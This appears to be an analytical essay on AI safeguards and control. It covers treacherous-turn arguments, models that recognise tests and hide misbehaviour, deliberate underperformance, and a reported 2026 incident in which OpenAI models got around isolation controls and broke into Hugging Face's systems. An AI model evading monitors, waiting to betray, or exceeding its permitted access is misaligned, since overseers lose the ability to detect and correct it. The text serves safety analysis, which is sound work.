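An opponent that reasons more deeply and knows the checks can also simulate them and predict exactly when they will react. Alon and colleagues allow for this, which is why their deceiver keeps posing as random. The checks still limit how much it can take undetected, at least when the gains come in small amounts over many rounds.

Checks for changes in the attacker's behaviour offer much less protection if the first abnormal act does most of the damage. In the original vault game, where every theft is visible, an attacker that chooses at random for 100 nights will normally pass any test for randomness. If it then goes to the small vault every night, a test of the whole record at the usual 5% level takes about 22 more nights to detect the change, because the long random stretch dilutes it. An alarm for ten small-vault attacks in a row goes off sooner, and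 has only about a 4% chance of a false alarm in 100 nights of random attacks.

If the stakes are the same every night, the attacker needs 100 nights of strikes to recover what it gave up during 100 nights of faking, so either test would make faking a losing strategy. But if the vaults held 200 times as much on night 101, neither test would help, because a single strike would be enough and would look like another random choice. Alon and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a last-minute betrayal and suggest that future versions should defend against it.

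### Would clumsy attempts come first?

AI systems may become willing to get around safeguards before or after they become skilled enough to do it unseen. The order partly determines how much it should reassure a developer to see no attempts. If willingness comes first, developers should catch some clumsy attempts while the systems are still weak. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, expects this. He defends this view in the comments on his 2025 essay *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

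Barak's main argument is that developers release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually along the series, and to cause increasingly large failures well before a model could cause a catastrophe. To avoid such failures, models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still being imperfect at everything else. They would also have to care only about taking over, and be willing to let a later model do it. But Barak thinks developers might "explain away" the failures and end up having "had many shots and missed them all".

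The argument about perfection is strong if slips are independent. A model that successfully hides its intentions 99% of the time has about a one in 23,000 chance of doing so 1,000 times in a row. The argument is weaker if all the monitors share a blind spot, because a model that avoids detection once may then avoid it every time.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the important change is in what the AI can get away with. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI's good behaviour while it is too weak to win against humans is poor evidence of how it would behave once it could. They compare this to testing whether a colleague would be a safe dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople can still stop him. On this view, gradual progress doesn't help much, because developers still have to apply what they learned from AIs that could not win to AIs that can.

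Barak replies that there would be many Bobs, who might move up from intern to manager or from mayor to governor, and all of them would have to seem perfectly helpful along the way. Another participant points out that a change of conditions may not matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares show that developers cannot test the final step directly, but they do not show how likely the developers' methods are to fail there.

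#### Falling rates of misbehaviour

Other critics doubt that developers would see the growing failures Barak expects. As models get better at recognising tests, and as developers train them not to misbehave in ways that tests detect, observed misbehaviour could fall towards zero even if the models' underlying tendency to misbehave doesn't change. One participant warns that researchers who aim to drive the observed rate to zero will see each reduction as progress.

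Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers see misbehaviour in 8% of them. If a later model is equally prone to misbehave but recognises 95% of tests, they see it in 0.5%. The observed rate falls by a factor of 16, although the two models are equally dangerous outside the tests. Models can recognise tests without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview, so testers may not know how much of such a fall reflects better behaviour.

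Suppose also that models learn to hide misbehavior reliably long before they can do serious damage. Researchers can then study only the models that are too weak to do this, and have to hope that what they learn applies to stronger ones. Models that can almost hide reliably are the most useful to study, but they are also the hardest of the weaker models to catch. If such a model shows no misbehavior after a new training method, the method could have worked or the model could have become slightly better at hiding.

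The outcome therefore depends on whether models become willing to misbehave before or after they become able to hide it. A falling rate of misbehaviour is more convincing if it also appears in evidence that models cannot easily influence, such as records of real use that developers check by independent means.

#### A warning that took two months to understand

In 2026, AI models made the kind of visible attempts that Barak expected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models got around the controls meant to isolate them during training and internal tests, and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It later reviewed the training records and found that unauthorised communication between models had become more common during training, which fits Barak's expectation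 of gradual change.

OpenAI's models made clumsy attempts before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the company missed the significance of those attempts for about two months. The activity began on 12 May, and an OpenAI team saw part of it in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI led to an investigation, which traced the break-in to OpenAI's own models the next day.

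These models discussed their actions in their written reasoning. The incident is therefore good evidence that some misbehaviour appears early and openly, but weak evidence about models that recognise a test and wait to misbehave.

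## How strong an opponent should a safeguard assume?

When a safeguard can fail without anyone noticing, its designer can't wait to learn the opponent's strength from losses. The designer has to assume a strength in advance, which could be the measured strength, the greatest conceivable strength, or the measured strength plus a margin.

Most AI developers start by measuring what their models can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies, most of which define levels of dangerous capability and check models' test results against them. Security engineers have traditionally started by assuming a strong opponent instead.

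### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, which cryptographers now call *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a complete description of it. Only the key has to stay secret, and a key is short and easy to change. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, restated the principle in 1949 as the assumption that the enemy knows the system. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao took the same approach to networks, assuming an attacker who can read, block and forge any message but cannot break the encryption.

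Stackelberg security games also follow the principle, with each night's random draw serving as the secret key. A guard who plays maximin in the vault game could post the probabilities on the door without raising the most they can expect to lose.

The principle makes practical sense because a designer can't observe what the enemy has found out, and replacing a compromised design can take years. It also doesn't rely on an estimate of the enemy, so it doesn't go out of date when the enemy improves.

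Cryptographers can assume a strong attacker partly because strengthening a key is so easy. One more bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and the user hardly notices. Even so, cryptographers don't usually plan for unlimited computing power, which would defeat most ciphers in use. Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months, and recommended longer keys for data that has to stay secret for longer. So cryptographers assume the worst about what the attacker knows, but they estimate its resources and add a margin.

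### What it costs to overestimate

Guards don't get stronger as cheaply as keys do, and maximin gives up the savings that a weak attacker's mistakes would allow.

With AI systems, the larger drawback of assuming the strongest possible opponent is often lost usefulness. Maximin works in the vault game because the attacker has only two moves. A developer who can't list everything a system might do can't identify a worst case to plan against in the same way, and the strongest conceivable system might get around any safeguard that still let it do useful work. A developer who took the assumption literally would therefore not run the system at all.

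Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a drawback that comes from competition. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. That may justify accepting more risk, but it isn't evidence that the models are weaker than feared.

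Overestimating an opponent can also direct a defence at the wrong threat. The Los Angeles airport plan was designed for a perfect attacker, and it left one gate almost unguarded even though about a tenth of the players chose that gate. A developer could make the same mistake by putting all its effort into catching brilliant, hidden schemes. The attempts that led up to the break-in at Hugging Face were clumsy and open, but OpenAI still took two months to understand them.

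### A break-even rule

The vault game shows how sure a defender has to be before planning for a weak opponent makes sense. Guarding the large vault every night, instead of three nights in four, saves 0.25 a night against a random attacker and costs 0.25 a night against a perfect one. Now let an attack by a strong opponent put *S* times as much at stake, because it waits until the vaults are full or does damage that nobody can undo. If π is the probability that the opponent is strong, planning for weakness is cheaper on average only when

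$$0.25\,(1-\pi) > 0.25\,S\,\pi, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \pi < \frac{1}{1+S}$$

With equal stakes the defender can tolerate even odds that the opponent is strong. With *S* = 99 the limit is 1%.

Other plans have stricter limits. The limit is 1/(1 + *rS*), where *r* is the plan's extra loss to a strong opponent divided by its saving against a weak one, at equal stakes. For the plan fitted to λ = 1, *r* is about 2, and the limit at *S* = 99 falls to 0.5%. For a guard who moves permanently to the small vault because the attacker seems to go there habitually, *r* is 3 and the limit is 0.3%.

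A defender would struggle to show from experience that the chance of a system being stronger than its tests indicate is as low as 1%. To rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence, the defender would need about 300 comparable systems, none of them stronger than its tests indicated. A long record from the system itself doesn't help if a strong opponent would have produced the same record on purpose.

It may be easier to lower *S*. A defender can do this by keeping less in the vaults or making the damage reversible. If *S* falls from 99 to 9, the defender can tolerate a 10% chance of a strong opponent without knowing anything more about it.

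### Adding a margin

The break-even rule treats the opponent as either weak or perfect. Often the realistic worry is an opponent a few times better than the tests suggested, and for that a defender can work out a margin. Let *U* be the upper end of today's estimate of ability, *d* the number of months in which ability doubles, *t* the number of months the safeguard has to last, and *g* the factor by which better elicitation would raise the estimate. The safeguard should assume an ability of

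$$A = U \times 2^{t/d} \times g$$

The period *t* starts when the testers measure the system, which can be well before the safeguard goes into use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic plans a new report every three to six months, so this one might have to serve until mid-February 2027, 214 days after the date it covers.

METR's faster doubling time for time horizons, 131 days, gives a growth factor over 214 days of

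$$2^{214/131} \approx 3.1$$

The slower one, 196 days, gives 2.1. If the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores also applied to horizons, the factor would be 8.6.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that reached 66 hours, so *U* is 66 hours. If better tools and prompts would double the horizon, which is only a guess, a safeguard that had to last 214 days from that measurement should be designed for a horizon of 66 × 3.1 × 2, or about 410 hours. That is about ten weeks of full-time work for a person, and 34 times the best estimate.

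Poor measurement accounts for the largest part of this margin. The top of the interval is 5.5 times the best estimate, while growth contributes a factor of 3.1. If better tests had brought the top of the interval down to 24 hours, the safeguard would have to assume only about 150 hours. Harder tests could therefore save more than they cost.

A 95% interval may be too narrow, though. It leaves roughly a 2.5% chance that the true value is above its upper limit, which is more than the break-even rule allows once *S* exceeds 39.

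#### The margin in the vault game

Suppose a defender has measured an attacker's λ at 1 and allows for growth by a factor of 3.1. Nobody has shown that λ grows as time horizons do, so this example only illustrates what a margin does. The table gives the change in average nightly loss compared with maximin, so a negative number means a smaller loss.

| Plan | Nights at the large vault | Attacker still has λ = 1 | Attacker now has λ = 3.1 | Attacker is perfect |
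|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the measurement, λ = 1 | 88% | −0.064 | +0.044 | +0.131 |
| Fitted to λ = 3.1 | 79% | −0.035 | −0.021 | +0.042 |
| Maximin | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the margin, the defender gives up a little under half of the saving if the attacker hasn't improved. But the plan still beats maximin if the attacker improves as expected, and keeps beating it until λ reaches about 6.5. It also cuts the loss to a perfect attacker by two-thirds.

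A margin helps much less when the defender has a great deal to lose. If a perfect attacker would put 99 times as much at stake, the plan with the margin beats maximin only while the chance of such an attacker is below 0.8%, compared with 0.5% without the margin. A margin protects against an opponent a few times stronger than measured, so a defender who mainly fears one far stronger than that is better off with a plan that doesn't use an estimate of the opponent's strength.

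#### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly, but it can jump, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's network tests. Sol scored zero, so multiplying its score by any factor would have predicted zero for Astra too. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its August assessment.

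A test can also be too easy to measure a model's full ability. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. A saturated test gives a lower limit on ability but no upper limit, so it can't supply *U*. Deliberate underperformance causes a similar problem, because multiplying a faked score by 3 doesn't make it reliable.

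Strategic competence has no agreed scale. Levels of reasoning can be ranked, but an opponent at level 6 isn't twice as good as one at level 3 in any sense a guard can use. Doubling the rationality parameter λ, by contrast, has a defined effect. It squares the odds that the attacker picks the better of two targets, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and doubling λ again makes them 81 to 1. But the value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs and on the game.

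### How often developers test again

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which newer versions have replaced, describes something close to the margin formula in words. The company planned "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set below each critical capability level (a level of ability that could cause severe harm without extra protections). The alert would go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If ability doubled every 131 days and tests ran every six months, the threshold would have to be about 38% of the critical level. Google DeepMind said it might test more often, or move the threshold, if progress became too fast for its "safety buffer". It also aimed to give models tools during the tests, to allow for what people would later build with the models.

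Google DeepMind (2025) kept early-warning tests central when it revised the framework, and said it would continue to apply protections before models reached the critical levels. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April and adds a category called Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

Anthropic publishes its main reports every three to six months, not with every new model. Two events trigger an analysis between reports. One is the public release of a model that Anthropic considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The other is a finding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, after which Anthropic has 30 days to publish. Both triggers depend on Anthropic's own judgement of what counts as significant, with no numerical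 margin.

OpenAI relies more on events to decide when to assess a system. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new frontier models before release, to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to existing models when a change in how people can use them makes the earlier assessment obsolete. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

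OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all at some point tied new tests to growth in *effective compute*, which is the computation used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024, Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation, while Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

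In Anthropic's example of progress doubling in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold. At those rates, the old triggers would have called for tests at these intervals.

| Increase in effective compute | Months between tests at normal speed | Months between tests at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 times (Anthropic, 2024) | 7.6 | 3.8 |
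| 6 times (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Unlike a fixed interval, a trigger of this kind automatically brings the next test forward when progress speeds up. Six months means a threefold increase at normal speed and a ninefold increase at double speed, so a developer that tested at fixed intervals would need a much larger margin when it was hardest to estimate. Anthropic's two extra triggers should reduce this problem if the company recognises a significant jump when one happens. However, effective compute does not include gains from better tools or longer reasoning.

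A developer may also have little time to react. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had concluded the night before publication that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in a forthcoming model, Astra. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. By not waiting for proof that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI in effect planned for the upper end of the estimate, as the margin formula recommends.

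Even a carefully defined threshold can leave room for argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold gives less warning if the developer and an outside reviewer can still disagree, almost four months later, about whether a model had crossed it.

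### A judgement with an expiry date

The August report also assesses *misalignment* risk, the risk that a model uses its access inside an organisation to do serious harm on its own initiative. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Its central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them.

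*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's summary, explains that several of Anthropic's other claims depend on this because they rely on the absence of visible misbehaviour as evidence that there is little misbehaviour. That is reasonable only if the models couldn't have hidden it. As in the example of the silent month, going longer without seeing misbehaviour doesn't make it any less likely that the models are hiding it.

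Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably stop most kinds of reversible harm from a model it uses internally. The argument has four steps: a model that tried to do harm would probably try several times, many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would notice at least one, and Anthropic would then act in time. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time. The first step is the least secure against a stronger opponent, because an attacker that had learned to wait for one good opportunity wouldn't need several attempts.

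METR staff reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

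The review was fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change any conclusions during the publication process.

Earlier assessments also relied on limited capability. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, partly because of that model's limitations. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, from February 2026, claimed that the model was unable to undermine the company's alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. METR (2026) reviewed that report in March, and its main disagreement concerned models that recognise tests, which could make the alignment results less informative.

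The argument may well have been right each time. But it has an expiry date, which the margin formula can give if someone can estimate how far the models are from being dangerous. If a model would need *M* times its present ability to defeat a safeguard, the judgement lasts for

$$t = d \,\log_2 M$$

If ability doubles every 131 days, a safety margin of a factor of 8 lasts about 13 months, and a factor of 2 lasts only about four. METR published its October review 97 days after the date that Anthropic's report covered. At that rate of growth, ability would have risen by a factor of about 1.7 in the meantime, and Anthropic had already released a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

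Nobody knows *M* for covert capabilities, and growth in those capabilities both uses up *M* and makes it harder to measure. A model that gets better at undermining oversight becomes more able to do harm and to pass the tests meant to detect that ability. A safeguard that already holds against a competent adversary doesn't stop working when the model becomes one. Evidence that a model has no wish to do harm also doesn't automatically expire as the model becomes more capable, although developers need new evidence whenever they change the training.

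Anthropic accepts that a model's weakness is only a temporary argument for its safety. Under its recommendations for the industry, a developer's safety case may "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to draw on restrictions on what models can access, review of the code they write, monitoring, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive or sabotage. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence for their safety. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for misaligned systems, but says it can't guarantee this for a technology that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

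The difficulty is that the other supports have to be strong enough before the models' limitations stop providing protection. In October, METR's reviewers still relied on those limitations more than on anything Anthropic had built to replace them.
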